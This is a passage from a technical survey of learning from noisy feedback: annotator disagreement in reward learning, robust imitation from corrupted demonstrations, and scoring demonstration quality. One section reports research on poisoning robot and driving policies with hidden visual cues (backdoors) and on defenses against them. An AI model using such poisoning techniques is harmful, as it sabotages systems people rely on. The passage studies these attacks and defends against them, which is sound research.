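But success rates are noisy here too. Suppose each driver makes ten passes and both groups succeed 95% of the time. With 70 passes in one group and 30 in the other, the standard error of the difference in success rates is 4.8 percentage points. Even if the observed rates were equal, one group's true success rate could be nine points lower. Reducing the standard error to one point would take about 2,300 passes.

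### Disagreement between annotators

The same problem arises in preference data, where there is no collision with an obstacle to reveal a mistake. If seven annotators prefer a concise answer and three prefer a detailed one, there may be no outcome that shows who is right.

Ordinary reward learning resolves such disagreements by a rule that few developers chose deliberately. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains that a Bradley-Terry reward model ranks answers by their Borda score when it has unlimited data and an unconstrained score for each answer. An answer's Borda score is the probability that a random annotator prefers it to a randomly drawn competitor. This rule favors answers that most people find acceptable over those that some love and others hate.

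Many developers go further and keep only the majority label for each pair, as Halpern and colleagues also note.

Win rates also don't show how strongly people prefer an answer. Suppose the seven value the concise answer more by 1, while the three value the detailed answer more by 5. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the concise answer wins 51% of comparisons, but the detailed answer has the higher average value, by 0.8. The concise answer would also win 51% if everyone valued it more by 0.055. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves more generally that anonymous preferences can't reveal the average reward, yet argues that the average reward across types of user is the right target when one policy has to serve them all.

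#### Distributional preference learning

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) fits a distribution of scores to each answer instead of a single score. The width of the distribution is meant to reveal hidden context, which is anything that affects the choice but is missing from the data, such as who the annotator was.

Suppose an answer is worth 3 to half the annotators and −3 to the rest. It wins 45% of comparisons against a competitor that everyone values at 1, and 55% against one that everyone values at −1. An answer that everyone values at 0 would win 27% and 73%. A divisive answer's win rate hardly depends on its competitor, and a wide distribution of scores can account for that.

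But if annotators clicked at random whenever this answer appeared, it would win 50% of the time against both competitors, and a wide distribution would again be the natural fit. So the width shows which answers need a closer look, but not whether differing values or carelessness caused it.

### What one answer per person can't reveal

Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, ask whether preference data can reveal which types of annotator exist. In their model, each annotator has a vector $\beta$ of weights on features of the answer, such as relevance or style. The vector's direction describes taste and its length describes consistency, so $\beta$ is related to the Boltzmann precision but not the same as it. The model assumes unlimited annotators who each state one preference.

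With two options, the types are not identifiable. If half the population has weights $\beta$ and half has $-\beta$, the share preferring the first answer is

$$\tfrac12\,\sigma(\Delta) + \tfrac12\,\sigma(-\Delta) = \tfrac12$$

for every pair, whatever the gap $\Delta$. A population with no preferences at all would give the same result.

Offering a third answer can reveal a split in preferences that pairwise comparisons miss. Suppose half the annotators value a formal, a neutral and a casual answer at 2, 0 and −2, and the other half value them at −2, 0 and 2. Every pair still splits evenly. But when people pick the best of the three, the neutral answer wins only 12% of the time, because most people choose the style they prefer over the compromise. It would win 33% of the time if everyone were indifferent or clicking at random.

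In econometrics, Fox and colleagues proved the general theorem in 2012, showing that single choices among three or more options determine the whole distribution of $\beta$. The theorem requires that the features vary enough, that the options people see don't depend on their type, and that the distribution's moments don't grow too fast. It also assumes that the reward is linear in known features.

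The paper's subtitle, *The Necessity of Ternary Preferences*, is a little too strong, because the impossibility applies to a single binary answer per person. Chidambaram and colleagues show that many varied binary choices from one person also identify that person's weights. They consider this impractical because the number of comparisons has to grow with the number of features, and Liu and colleagues list 768 features for a small GPT-2 model and 12,288 for GPT-3. Recovering which types of people exist is easier than recovering each person's exact weights. Halpern and colleagues describe results in which two comparisons per annotator are enough to recover the types, under mild conditions.

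#### A test with opposed personalities

To test this, Chidambaram and colleagues built EM-DPO, an algorithm that uses expectation-maximization to estimate each annotator's type while training a separate policy for each type. They simulated three personalities, two of them exact opposites, and gave each simulated person one choice between phrases. The table shows the percentage of each personality's choices that the best policy for that personality predicted.

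| Method | Personality 1 | Personality 2 (opposite of 1) | Personality 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO, one policy | 53.2 | 51.2 | 66.6 |
| EM-DPO, two options | 51.5 | 55.0 | 65.1 |
| EM-DPO, three options | 58.4 | 58.4 | 63.4 |
| DPO with known types | 76.0 | 77.3 | 71.0 |

Adding the third option helps with the two opposed personalities, as the theory predicts, but most of the gap to results with known types remains. A choice among three options also gives more information than a choice between two, so identifiability may not explain the whole gain. On simulated opinion-poll data from four countries, where each person answered 32 questions, EM-DPO was about as accurate as plain DPO.

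### Answers that express no preference

So far, we have assumed that every annotator either has a preference or misclicks. But a thoughtful annotator may have no preference and still have to choose, because the interface has no option to abstain.

*What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) shows that a 50–50 split among anonymous annotators fits three different populations: one where everyone wavers, one where half firmly prefer each answer, and one where nobody has a preference and everyone picks at random. A developer would want to average out the wavering in the first, personalize for the second, and rewrite the question for the third, but can't tell them apart because the data are identical.

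Asking the same person twice exposes the firm split. Let $D_{\text{diff}}$ be how often two different people disagree about a question, and $D_{\text{same}}$ how often one person disagrees with their own earlier answer. Then

$$D_{\text{diff}} - D_{\text{same}} = \frac{\tau}{2},$$

where $\tau$ measures lasting differences between people. If seven annotators choose A 95% of the time and three choose B 95% of the time, different people disagree 43.5% of the time and the same person only 9.5%. If everyone instead chose A 68% of the time, both figures would be 43.5%. An option to abstain reveals how many people have no preference. Together, the two additions separate all three cases.

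With the gaps used in the paper's main simulation, the theorem's guarantee requires about 9,000 repeated pairs of answers for one question at 95% confidence. The simulation worked with at most 64 pairs, alongside 512 ordinary answers, but its data followed the model exactly. Real annotators may also remember their first answer, which would make a careless answer look like a firm one.

A lasting difference need not reflect different values. Cleo's would last too, because she would coast on every repeat. Saravanan and colleagues do not claim that all persistent disagreement deserves respect. Conversely, *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) does not treat its fitted preference scale as a measure of annotation noise.

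#### Rating the same greeting three times

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that researchers should check whether answers express preferences before deciding how to combine them. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people answer questions they have no opinion on. One annotator in the PRISM dataset rated the same exchange, "Hello" followed by an offer of help, at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

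They found 44 cases in PRISM where the same person rated an identical prompt and response at least 15 points apart. They classified 25 as "non-attitudes", with no preference behind the rating, and 14 as preferences formed on the spot. Four looked like misreadings, and only one looked like a real but unsettled view. These counts cover only the inconsistent cases, so they don't show that most ratings lack a preference behind them. The classification also depends partly on content. For example, an unstable rating of a greeting counts as a non-attitude because greetings give people little to have a preference about.

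Wording also affects ratings. In PluriHarms, one person gave a harm rating of 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing. Across pairs that the researchers judged equivalent, 16.7% of the ratings differed by more than 30 points.

Consistency checks don't detect when people interpret a question differently, as Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge. Someone who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will pass every check, and so will a colleague who always takes it to mean "comforting". Because they disagree about what the question means, the remedy is to write a better question.

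### Who loses weight

Reliability weighting can reverse a minority's votes instead of just ignoring them. If seven annotators choose A 95% of the time and three choose B 95% of the time, Crowd-BT would estimate a reliability of 0.95 for the seven and 0.05 for the three. It would then count each minority vote for B as evidence for A.

Treating every disagreement as a difference in values also causes problems. Suppose ten people judge whether a chatbot should explain how to disable reactor safeguards. Seven say no 95% of the time, and three click at random without reading the question. On average, 18.5% of the answers will favor explaining it, and most of those will come from the three who clicked at random. A system that tried to represent every view fairly would then give weight to a view that hardly anyone holds.

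Ghafouri and colleagues examined which annotators a consistency filter would remove from PluriHarms by splitting them at the median rate of inconsistency. The more consistent half rated prompts 13.19 points more harmful on a 100-point scale, and the correlation between annotators' inconsistency and their average harm rating was −0.65. Filtering out the inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts.

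In the analysis, the 13 points are the gap between the two halves, although the paper's abstract presents them as the effect of filtering. Dropping one of two equal halves would move the overall average by about half as much. The number of reversed verdicts is more worrying.

A filter like this would make a model stricter about harm. Whether that corrects the model or biases it depends on why permissive raters are less consistent. They may be paying less attention, but the scale itself could also produce the pattern. Someone who rates nearly everything above 90 can't contradict themselves by 15 points, while someone who uses the middle of the scale easily can.

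Demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained little or none of the inconsistency. This suggests that the filter wouldn't remove one demographic group, and it also means that developers can't screen out inconsistent annotators by background. However, the people the filter would remove share a higher threshold for calling a prompt harmful. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering or weighting by consistency would produce a better reward model.

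What counts as "better" also depends on whose preferences the model is meant to learn. Liu and colleagues list several possible targets, including the preferences of the average person, of a subgroup or of each individual, and a compromise that works for everyone. Answers from an annotator with unusual but stable tastes make it harder to learn the average person's preferences but are essential for learning each individual's. The same reliability weight can therefore be right for one model and wrong for another trained on the same answers.

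## Learning from corrupted and adversarial demonstrations

Each method so far assumes that demonstrators err in a particular way, whether through random noise, a biased reward or one shared kind of bad behavior, and it can fail when real errors are different. Research on corrupted data doesn't assume any particular kind of error. *Robust Imitation Learning from Corrupted Demonstrations* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2022) starts with state-action pairs from an expert and lets an adversary replace any fraction $\epsilon < 0.5$ of them with anything. The adversary doesn't have to be real, because a method that withstands the worst possible replacement also withstands any accident that affects no more of the data.

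Random noise scatters actions around the right one, so much of it averages out, but the errors from a recording fault don't. If a camera runs a quarter of a second behind the joint readings, every image in that session is paired with the wrong action. ILEED would probably lower the operator's skill rating even though the fault has nothing to do with skill, and the operator's good sessions would lose influence too. Deliberate tampering is even harder to handle, because the person responsible can choose changes that do the most damage or attract the least attention.

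### Why the median resists corruption

Cloning minimizes an average loss, and a single extreme value can move an average as far as it likes. Suppose we split a dataset into five blocks and compute the average loss in each:

| Corrupted blocks | Block losses | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 50 | 10.8 | 1.1 |
| 2 | 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 50, 50 | 20.6 | 1.1 |
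| 3 | 0.9, 1.0, 50, 50, 50 | 30.4 | 50 |

Corrupted blocks with very low losses could shift the median a little, but it stays within the range of the clean blocks until the corrupted blocks are in the majority.

An estimate's breakdown point is the fraction of arbitrary data it can tolerate, which is one half for the median and zero for the mean. Without outside information, no method can do better than one half, because a corrupted majority can look exactly like clean expert data, with the real expert's recordings appearing to be the corruption.

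### Median-of-means imitation

The median of individual losses would be the most robust choice, but cloning minimizes their mean. Averaging the losses within blocks before taking the median brings the result closer to that mean. Larger blocks bring it closer still but are easier to contaminate, because one corrupted pair is enough to spoil a block. If 90 of 900 pairs are corrupted, at most 30% of the 300 blocks of three contain a corrupted pair, but all 90 blocks of ten could.

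Liu and colleagues therefore limit the block size to $b \le 1/(3\epsilon)$, which keeps at least two thirds of the blocks clean. This allows up to three pairs per block at 10% corruption but only one at 20%, which leaves nothing to average within a block. No block size satisfies the limit when corruption exceeds one third, although their definition allows corruption up to one half.

Their method, Robust Behavior Cloning, trains a policy $\pi$ together with a rival policy $\pi'$. If $\ell_j$ is the average cloning loss in block $j$, the objective is

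$$\min_\pi\,\max_{\pi'}\ \operatorname{median}_j\big(\ell_j(\pi) - \ell_j(\pi')\big).$$

Comparing two policies on the same block cancels some of the variation between blocks that simply contain easier or harder states. Each round has four steps:

1. Divide the pairs at random into blocks.
2. Compute the difference between the two policies' losses in each block.
3. Find the block with the median difference.
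4. Use that block to update $\pi$ so that the difference falls, and $\pi'$ so that it rises.

The rival improves by imitating the expert better, so $\pi$ has to do the same to keep up.

#### The guarantee

Liu and colleagues state that, with high probability, the learned policy's return falls short of the expert's by at most

$$O\!\left(\frac{1}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{N}+\tau}\right).$$

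Here $N$ is the number of pairs, $\gamma$ the discount factor, $|\Pi|$ the number of candidate policies and $\delta$ the allowed probability of failure, up to a constant. $\tau$ is the final value of the objective. The first term under the root shrinks with more data and matches the rate for cloning clean data. But $\tau$ includes a part of order $\epsilon$ that remains however much data we collect.

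This bound is very loose for long tasks. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and rewards between 0 and 1, no policy can fall short by more than 100, but the factor in front of the square root is 10,000. Ignoring constants, the bound is useful only if the sum under the root is below 0.0001, and 10% corruption contributes a term of order 0.1.

The proof also has a gap. It multiplies one block's loss by $N/b$ and then moves that factor outside the average of an exponential, but Jensen's inequality gives the opposite direction from the one the proof needs. The step in effect treats a block of three pairs as having the statistical precision of the whole dataset, so the argument as written doesn't establish the first term under the root.

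*Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (2026) gives a better theoretical dependence on $\epsilon$ for a related problem, in which several agents learn from corrupted human feedback. The error grows almost in proportion to $\epsilon$, again for $\epsilon$ below one half. However, the result requires data with very broad coverage, and one term grows exponentially with episode length.

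#### The experiments

Liu and colleagues tested their method on four simulated robots (Hopper, Walker2D, HalfCheetah and Ant), using 60,000 expert state-action pairs and corrupting up to 20% of the actions. They replaced these actions with the extremes of the allowed range ($-1$ or $+1$) or with values drawn uniformly between them. Robust cloning scored almost as well as the expert throughout, while ordinary cloning failed badly.

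With 15% of the actions corrupted, ordinary cloning didn't improve as the dataset grew from 5,000 to 80,000 pairs. This is because the policies minimize squared error, so with unlimited data they learn the average action in each state. Corrupted actions that are $-1$ or $+1$ at random average to zero, which shrinks every learned action by 15%. An expert action of 0.50 becomes 0.43, and more data don't correct this error.

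Robust cloning takes more computing time than ordinary cloning because every round evaluates the loss on the whole dataset. To reach 95% of the expert's score, it took between 2.4 and 4.2 times as long as ordinary cloning on clean data. On Hopper, it took 368 seconds, compared with 88 for ordinary cloning.

The tests used much milder corruption than the definition allows. The corrupted actions were random, and the states still came from an undisturbed expert, as if the file had been damaged after recording. A poor demonstrator would also have reached different states, and a real adversary would have coordinated the changes.

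### RIL-Co: two classifiers that label for each other

Tangkaratt, Charoenphakdee and Sugiyama bring robustness to adversarial imitation in *Robust Imitation Learning from Noisy Demonstrations* (2020). They show that it can come from the loss used to train the classifier. Their method, RIL-Co, uses a symmetric loss, which satisfies

$$\ell(z) + \ell(-z) = c$$

for some constant $c$. The usual logistic loss is not symmetric. It costs about 10 when the classifier gives a demonstrated pair a score of $-10$, and about 20 when the score is $-20$, so a few bad pairs can dominate training. The sigmoid loss $1/(1+e^{z})$ is symmetric and never exceeds 1.

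Symmetry also makes the effect of bad data easy to calculate. Suppose a share $\alpha$ of the demonstrations is expert behavior, and the classifier $g$ has to tell the demonstrations from a mixture of half learner behavior and half non-expert behavior. If a share $\kappa$ of the learner's behavior is expert-like and the rest is non-expert, the classifier's average loss is

$$\tfrac12\Big[\big(\alpha - \tfrac{\kappa}{2}\big)\big(\mathbb{E}_{E}[\ell(g)] - \mathbb{E}_{N}[\ell(g)]\big) + c\Big],$$

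where $E$ stands for expert pairs and $N$ for non-expert ones. While $\alpha - \kappa/2$ is positive, the best classifier is the same one that would best separate expert from non-expert pairs if every label were correct. Bad data weaken the signal without changing its direction.

The learner is trained to make the classifier's task harder, which increases $\kappa$. If $\alpha$ is above one half, the factor stays positive until the learner is fully expert. If $\alpha$ is 0.4, the factor reaches zero at $\kappa = 0.8$, and training stops improving the learner.

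The mixture requires examples of non-expert behavior, as IC-GAIL's does. IC-GAIL gets them from confidence scores, while RIL-Co uses two classifiers that label demonstrated pairs for each other. A single classifier trained on its own labels would tend to reinforce its mistakes, whereas with two, a mistake becomes entrenched only if both make it. Exchanging labels also depends on the expert majority, because if most of the data were non-expert, both classifiers would probably learn to label the expert's pairs as non-expert.

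In tests on simulated control tasks with 0% to 40% non-expert data, RIL-Co was more robust than the competing methods. VILD, one of these methods, failed when the poor demonstrators acted consistently, because it models errors as random noise. RIL-Co doesn't require such a model, but its policy has to be run in the environment during training.

### Cloning from noisy demonstrations

*Behavioral Cloning from Noisy Demonstrations* (Sasaki and Yamashina, 2021) repeats weighted cloning, using each round's policy to set the weights for the next, as in the earlier example with Ana and Ben. The method uses neither practice nor quality labels.

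Their full version trains five policies on separate parts of the data and averages them, then repeats this for five rounds, which takes about 25 times as much computing as ordinary cloning. On a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the expert scores 1, the averages over four simulated bodies were:

| | One policy | Five policies |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cloning | 0.20 | 0.44 |
| Reweighted cloning | 0.37 | 0.75 |

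Averaging and reweighting therefore both help. The results varied widely between tasks. The full method roughly matched the expert on Ant and HalfCheetah but scored only 0.57 on Hopper and 0.36 on Walker2d.

#### More than half of the actions wrong

Another test pooled 20 sets of demonstrations with error rates from 5% to 100%, so just over half of the actions were random. The method still matched the expert on all three tasks, with scores between 1.00 and 1.09. 2IWIL did about as well, but it had quality labels and access to the environment. GAIL, which had access to the environment but no quality labels, scored at most 0.11.

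Random errors spread over the whole range of actions, so the expert's actions still form the highest peak in the action distribution when they are in the minority. This is consistent with the limit of one half, which applies to arbitrary corruption.

A method that follows the highest peak in the action distribution can settle on a repeated error even when an expert supplies most of the actions. Suppose 70% of the actions in some state come from the expert, with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the other 30% come from a repeated error, with a standard deviation of 0.1. The error's peak is then higher, at about 1.20 compared with about 0.56 for the expert's.

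Sasaki and Yamashina observed this weakness when they replaced the random errors with a constant action of zero. Their method did worse than with either kind of random error they tried, and they list the problem as a limitation. Liu and colleagues add that reweighting can discount genuine actions that have a low probability under the policy. In their own tests, median-of-means outperformed Sasaki and Yamashina's method, including on small datasets.

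Another option is to repair the bad demonstrations. *Restoring Noisy Demonstration for Imitation Learning With Diffusion Models* (2025) does this with diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from data, and uses Sasaki and Yamashina's method as a baseline. Repair could preserve data that weighting would throw away, but it's less clear what it could recover from an action that an adversary had replaced.

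### A small set of trusted recordings

A few verified recordings can take the place of the majority assumption. Pandian and Baheri (2025), in *Density-Ratio Weighted Behavioral Cloning*, train a classifier $d$ to tell verified trajectories from the main dataset. They then weight each trajectory $\tau$ in the main dataset by

$$w(\tau) = \frac{d(\tau)}{1-d(\tau)},$$

limited to between 0.001 and 2. This estimates the correct weight from confidence weighting, applied to whole trajectories.

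The experiments used four simulated bodies and corrupted trajectories by adding noise to the states or actions, shuffling recorded next states, or reversing rewards. With up to 60% of the trajectories corrupted, the method kept over 80% of its original performance. Ordinary cloning would keep about 52% with 60% corrupted, according to the paper's linear fit.

Pandian and Baheri present their error bound as independent of the amount of corruption, but this holds only if the upper limit on the weights is at least $1/(1-\alpha)$, where $\alpha$ is the corrupted share. A limit of 2 is therefore enough for 50% corruption, but 60% corruption requires at least 2.5.

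The results at 100% corruption are puzzling. When every trajectory has the same kind of corruption, the weights should be nearly equal, and the method should behave like ordinary cloning. But on HalfCheetah with corrupted actions, it scored above 10,000, while ordinary cloning scored about 2,500. Since no trajectories were clean, something other than finding clean ones must explain the gap.

The verified set contained 20% of the expert trajectories. A policy cloned from that set alone might already perform well, but Pandian and Baheri don't include it as a baseline. Their corruptions were also mostly random, so the classifier didn't have to recognize tampering designed to resemble the verified set.

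### Tampering that leaves normal performance intact

An adversary may want to plant a backdoor, a hidden response that a policy shows only when a particular cue is present, rather than make the policy worse in general. *Dataset Poisoning Attacks on Behavioral Cloning Policies* (Kalra, Datta and colleagues, 2025) measures the effect on a simulated racing car of altering the images in about 2.3% of the training data. The policy trained on the altered data earned an average reward of 839, compared with 841 for a policy trained on clean data. But when the cue was present, it accelerated 96% of the time, while the clean policy did so 31% of the time.

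An ordinary test drive would not reveal the cue's effect, which depended on when the cue appeared. In a test that limited the cue to 100 appearances, showing it at random moments reduced the average reward from 833 to 795, while showing it at critical moments, such as sharp turns, reduced the reward to about $-4{,}700$.

Kalra and colleagues changed only the images and kept the expert's actions, so a method that estimates skill from actions would rate the altered recordings as fully expert. The guarantee of median-of-means imitation doesn't rule out a backdoor either, even if we accept its proof. It limits the learned policy's average difference from the expert over states that the expert visits, and those states don't contain the cue.

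In *Backdoors in Learning-Based Industrial Robotic Arm Manipulation*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) found similar effects on two commercial robot arms after altering five training episodes, 10% of the total. Across two tasks, the arms succeeded in 37 of 40 trials without the cue and performed the unwanted behavior in 36 of 40 trials with it. The unwanted movements stayed within the arms' physical limits, so a monitor that checks only speed and force would allow them. The researchers did not compare these results with those from arms trained on clean data, so they could have missed a small loss in normal performance.

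They also compared two defenses on a sorting task. Retraining on additional clean data did little. With the cue present, the unwanted behavior still occurred in three or four of five trials, and the arm never completed the task. The other defense left the policy unchanged and filtered its camera images, detecting and removing suspicious objects outside the task area. With this filter, the arm completed all five trials. Zhang and colleagues also count one unwanted behavior, which is hard to reconcile with five successes unless the arm recovered or the counts come from separate runs. Over ten minutes, the filter changed the number of completed cycles from 31 to 32 on a desktop graphics card and from 32 to 29 on a small onboard computer.

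Five trials are too few to compare success rates precisely, and the filter would miss a cue on the objects the arm has to handle. Still, this defense examines the policy's observations during execution, when skill estimation can't help.

### When skill estimates help against tampering

*SoK* (2025), a security review of humanoid robots, lists down-weighting tampered or poor demonstrations as a defense for robots that learn from teleoperation logs. Knowing who recorded each demonstration can make this defense more effective. Suppose one of 20 equal contributors tampers with half of their recordings, or 2.5% of the dataset. A filter that judges each recording separately has to catch every altered one. If we know who made each recording, we can remove everything from that contributor after the filter catches even a few, though this also discards their good recordings, which are another 2.5%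 of the dataset.

Knowing who contributed each recording could also make median-of-means more practical. With random blocks, a few scattered corruptions require tiny blocks. If each contributor's recordings formed one block, a dishonest contributor could spoil only their own block, and blocks could contain thousands of pairs. But contributors with different styles would then produce very different blocks, and Liu and colleagues use only random blocks.

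A high skill rating can make a demonstrator's tampering more harmful. ILEED, for example, gives an unusual action more weight when the demonstrator has a high expertise level. If someone supplied good recordings for months and then altered a few, the altered ones would also get the higher weight. Estimating reliability separately for each period would limit this, but each estimate would use less data.

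Contributors who coordinate are a further problem, because methods that infer skill from agreement treat people who repeat each other's errors as reliable. One person with several accounts would count as several independent demonstrators. None of the experiments above includes such contributors, and the closest evidence is Sasaki and Yamashina's result that one repeated error did more harm than scattered errors. A vetted reference set helps because its demonstrations are trusted regardless of how many contributors agree with them.

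Filters also wrongly flag data from honest contributors. *TraceGuard* (2026), which proposes a filter for training data that combine several types of input, warns that filtering can remove legitimate examples at different rates from different sources, and that removing an example doesn't prove that the contributor meant harm. Data from an operator whose camera lags, or from a driver who always passes on the right, could look just as suspicious as altered files.

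## Testing whether quality scores improve the trained policy

Engineers often select robot demonstrations without modeling the operator. They compute a quality score for each recording and train only on the recordings with the best scores. A score may track operators' skill without identifying the recordings that harm the policy. Even when it does identify them, dropping them may not help, because this also removes whatever was useful in them.

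### Duration, smoothness and spectral power

The simplest score is duration, where shorter recordings score better. Smoothness scores measure how abruptly the movement changes. One such score is jerk, the rate of change of acceleration, which increases with tremors and sudden corrections. Another is spectral arc length, which measures how complicated the frequency spectrum of the speed is. All take little computation and need no trained policy.

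Sojib and colleagues propose scoring each recording by its total spectral power, $W$. A Fourier transform describes the gripper's path as a sum of oscillations at different frequencies, and $W$ is the sum of their squared amplitudes. They argue that clumsy operators add power at high frequencies, so a low $W$ should indicate a smooth recording.

Xu and colleagues show that the score measures something else. Let $x(t)$ be the gripper's position at step $t$ of a recording with $T$ steps, and $X(k)$ its Fourier transform. By Parseval's identity, the total power is

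$$W = \sum_k \|X(k)\|^2 = T\sum_t \|x(t)\|^2 = T^2\,\overline{\|x\|^2},$$

where $\overline{\|x\|^2}$ is the gripper's average squared distance from the origin of the coordinate system. The order of the positions doesn't matter, so shuffling a smooth path into random jumps would leave the score unchanged.

On each robomimic task, the standard deviation of that average squared distance is only 3.4% to 4.5% of its mean, so $W$ is nearly proportional to $T^2$. On Square, an average Worse demonstration is 1.93 times as long as an average Better one, so its score is about 3.7 times as high. A 4.5% difference in the average squared distance changes the score as much as a 2% difference in length. The rank correlation between spectral power and length is 0.999 on Square, and the two scores select the same 150 of its 300 demonstrations.

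Using velocities instead of positions changes the ranking more, reducing the correlation with length to 0.858. But the total power over all frequencies still doesn't distinguish slow movements from fast tremors.

### Mutual information between states and actions

DemInf, which Hejna, Mirchandani and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Robot Data Curation with Mutual Information Estimators*, scores demonstrations by how well the state predicts the action. Mutual information is

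$$I(S;A) = H(A) - H(A\mid S),$$

where $H(A)$ is the entropy of the actions overall and $H(A\mid S)$ is the entropy that remains once the state is known.

Suppose half of a driver's states are junctions, where braking is right, and half are open road, where accelerating is right. A driver who always acts correctly scores 1 bit, and one who is right 90% of the time scores 0.53 bits. A driver who always accelerates is predictable but scores zero, because the action doesn't depend on the state. But a driver who accelerates at every junction and brakes on every open road also scores 1 bit. The score measures how consistently the action depends on the state, whether or not the action is right, and Hejna and colleagues assume that every demonstration completes the task.

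Estimating mutual information from a few hundred demonstrations takes several steps:

1. Train networks that compress each state and each short sequence of actions into a few numbers.
2. For each state-action pair, find the distance to its $k$-th nearest neighbor, counting two pairs as close only if both their states and their actions are similar.
3. Count how many states lie within that distance regardless of their actions, and how many actions do regardless of their states. Lower counts give the pair a higher score.
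4. Average the scores over each trajectory.

If operators act differently in similar states, the nearest state-action pair is far away and many states fall within that distance, which lowers the score. Hejna and colleagues don't remove individual low-scoring pairs because this could remove the grasps, since even skilled operators close the gripper at slightly different moments. A long pause can raise the score because a motionless robot is very predictable, so they recommend removing pauses before scoring.

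Sojib and colleagues report that ranking one dataset took about 300 minutes with DemInf and 10 seconds with spectral power.

### Influence on known good actions or on rollouts

*Quality over Quantity* (QoQ) starts with a policy trained on all the data and a small validation set $V$ of demonstrations known to be good. For each state-action pair, it computes the gradient $g$ of the action's log-probability, scaled to length 1. The score of a training pair is

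$$\max_{(s',a')\in V}\; g(s',a')^\top g(s,a).$$

A high score means that training on the pair should also make at least one known good action more likely. The method takes the maximum over validation pairs because most of them are irrelevant to any given training pair. For instance, a grasping action is of little use for judging how to reach for the object. The method then averages the scores within each trajectory. Computing gradients for a large model takes a lot of computation, so the method computes them for only some of the network's layers and compresses the results.

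A low validation loss doesn't guarantee that the robot will succeed. The method of Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *CUPID*, therefore runs the trained policy and gives each of $m$ rollouts a return $R_j$ of $+1$ for success or $-1$ for failure. Leaving out a scaling factor, the score of demonstration $\xi$ is

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} R_j \sum_{(s',a')\in\tau_j}\ \sum_{(s,a)\in\xi} I\big((s',a'),(s,a)\big),$$

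where $I$ estimates how much the log-probability of action $a'$ in state $s'$ would change if the training pair $(s,a)$ counted slightly more. Demonstrations gain score by making the actions in successful rollouts more likely and lose it by making those in failed rollouts more likely.

Every action in a failed rollout counts as bad, even if one mistake caused the failure, so the estimate is noisy. Agia and colleagues used 100 rollouts in simulation and 25 on real robots, and found that the ranking became stable after 25 to 50 rollouts on the Square task. Calculating the scores takes about as much compute as training the policy.

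Xu and colleagues found that rankings were much less stable when they also retrained the scoring policy. On Square, the rankings from three scoring policies correlated with one another at only 0.16 to 0.31. Any two policies' selections of 75 demonstrations had about 28 in common, compared with 19 expected by chance. Combining the three rankings took about 36 GPU-hours, not including training a policy on the selected data.

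### Comparing selections with random subsets and all the data

Xu and colleagues' CuraEval experiments kept 75, 150 or 225 of the 300 robomimic demonstrations for a task. They compared each selection with a random subset of the same size and with the full dataset. The first comparison shows whether selecting by score is better than selecting at random, and the second shows whether discarding demonstrations was worthwhile.

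They mainly trained diffusion policies, which produce actions by gradually removing noise from random numbers. They trained every policy for a given task for the same number of steps. On Square, they tested each policy in 200 rollouts and did three or six training runs per selection of demonstrations. The table shows average success rates on Square. Training on all 300 demonstrations gave 79.7%.

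| Selection on Square | 75 kept | 150 kept | 225 kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 62.5% | 70.7% | 76.3% |
| Shortest | 63.0% | 76.5% | 80.4% |
| Lowest spectral power | 66.0% | 76.0% | 79.6% |
| Lowest velocity power | – | 72.8% | 82.4% |
| Lowest jerk | – | 77.6% | 79.0% |
| CUPID | 62.8% | 77.2% | 82.0% |
| Most diverse paths | 41.7% | 68.5% | 77.0% |

Training on the shortest half of the demonstrations beat training on a random half by about six points, and training on the half with the lowest jerk beat it by about seven. Both gains remained statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons, as did the gain from velocity power with 225 demonstrations. However, training on the shortest half did worse than training on the full dataset.

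No selection significantly outperformed the full dataset on Square or Can. Xu and colleagues also tested a smaller set of selections with recurrent cloning on Square, and none of these significantly outperformed the full dataset either. On Can, training on the full dataset already gave a 96.7% success rate, so there was little room to improve.

These results don't rule out useful gains. With 225 demonstrations, the 95% interval for velocity power runs from 0.9 points worse than the full dataset to 6.4 points better. CUPID's runs from 1.5 points worse to 6.1 points better. Velocity power and the full dataset each had six training runs, and halving the width of the velocity power interval would take about 24 runs for each.

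### When choosing skilled operators didn't help

The shortest 75 Square demonstrations included 60 from the Better operators and three from the Worse ones, while a random 75 would contain about 25 from each tier. Yet policies trained on the shortest 75 and on a random 75 had almost the same success rates, at 63.0% and 62.5%. One possible reason is that the shortest demonstrations cover too few situations, for example mainly starting positions that make the task easy.

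A low share of skilled demonstrations can still be a warning sign. The diversity score in the table measures how much each demonstration adds to the variety of path shapes. The 75 highest-scoring demonstrations included 51 from the Worse operators and only two from the Better ones, and they averaged 403 steps, compared with 269 for the full dataset. Much of the variety probably came from fumbling. The policy trained on them succeeded 41.7% of the time, while policies trained on three random subsets succeeded 59.8% to 62.5% of the time. Xu and colleagues used a simplified version of the published diversity method, so this result may not apply to the original.

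Operator skill doesn't fully explain the damage. Two versions of another diversity method each chose 16 Better, 24 Okay and 35 Worse demonstrations, but the policies trained on those selections succeeded 47.0% and 58.0% of the time.

### A gain that disappeared under a different test

Xu and colleagues originally tested several saved versions of each policy with 50 rollouts and reported the best result. They later switched to 200 rollouts of the final version and a common random seed for evaluation. The table shows the same three training runs per condition under both procedures. The selections keep the 225 shortest Square demonstrations.

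| Policy | Original test: all data | Original test: shortest 225 | Revised test: all data | Revised test: shortest 225 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion | 76.7% | 86.7% | 80.5% | 79.5% |
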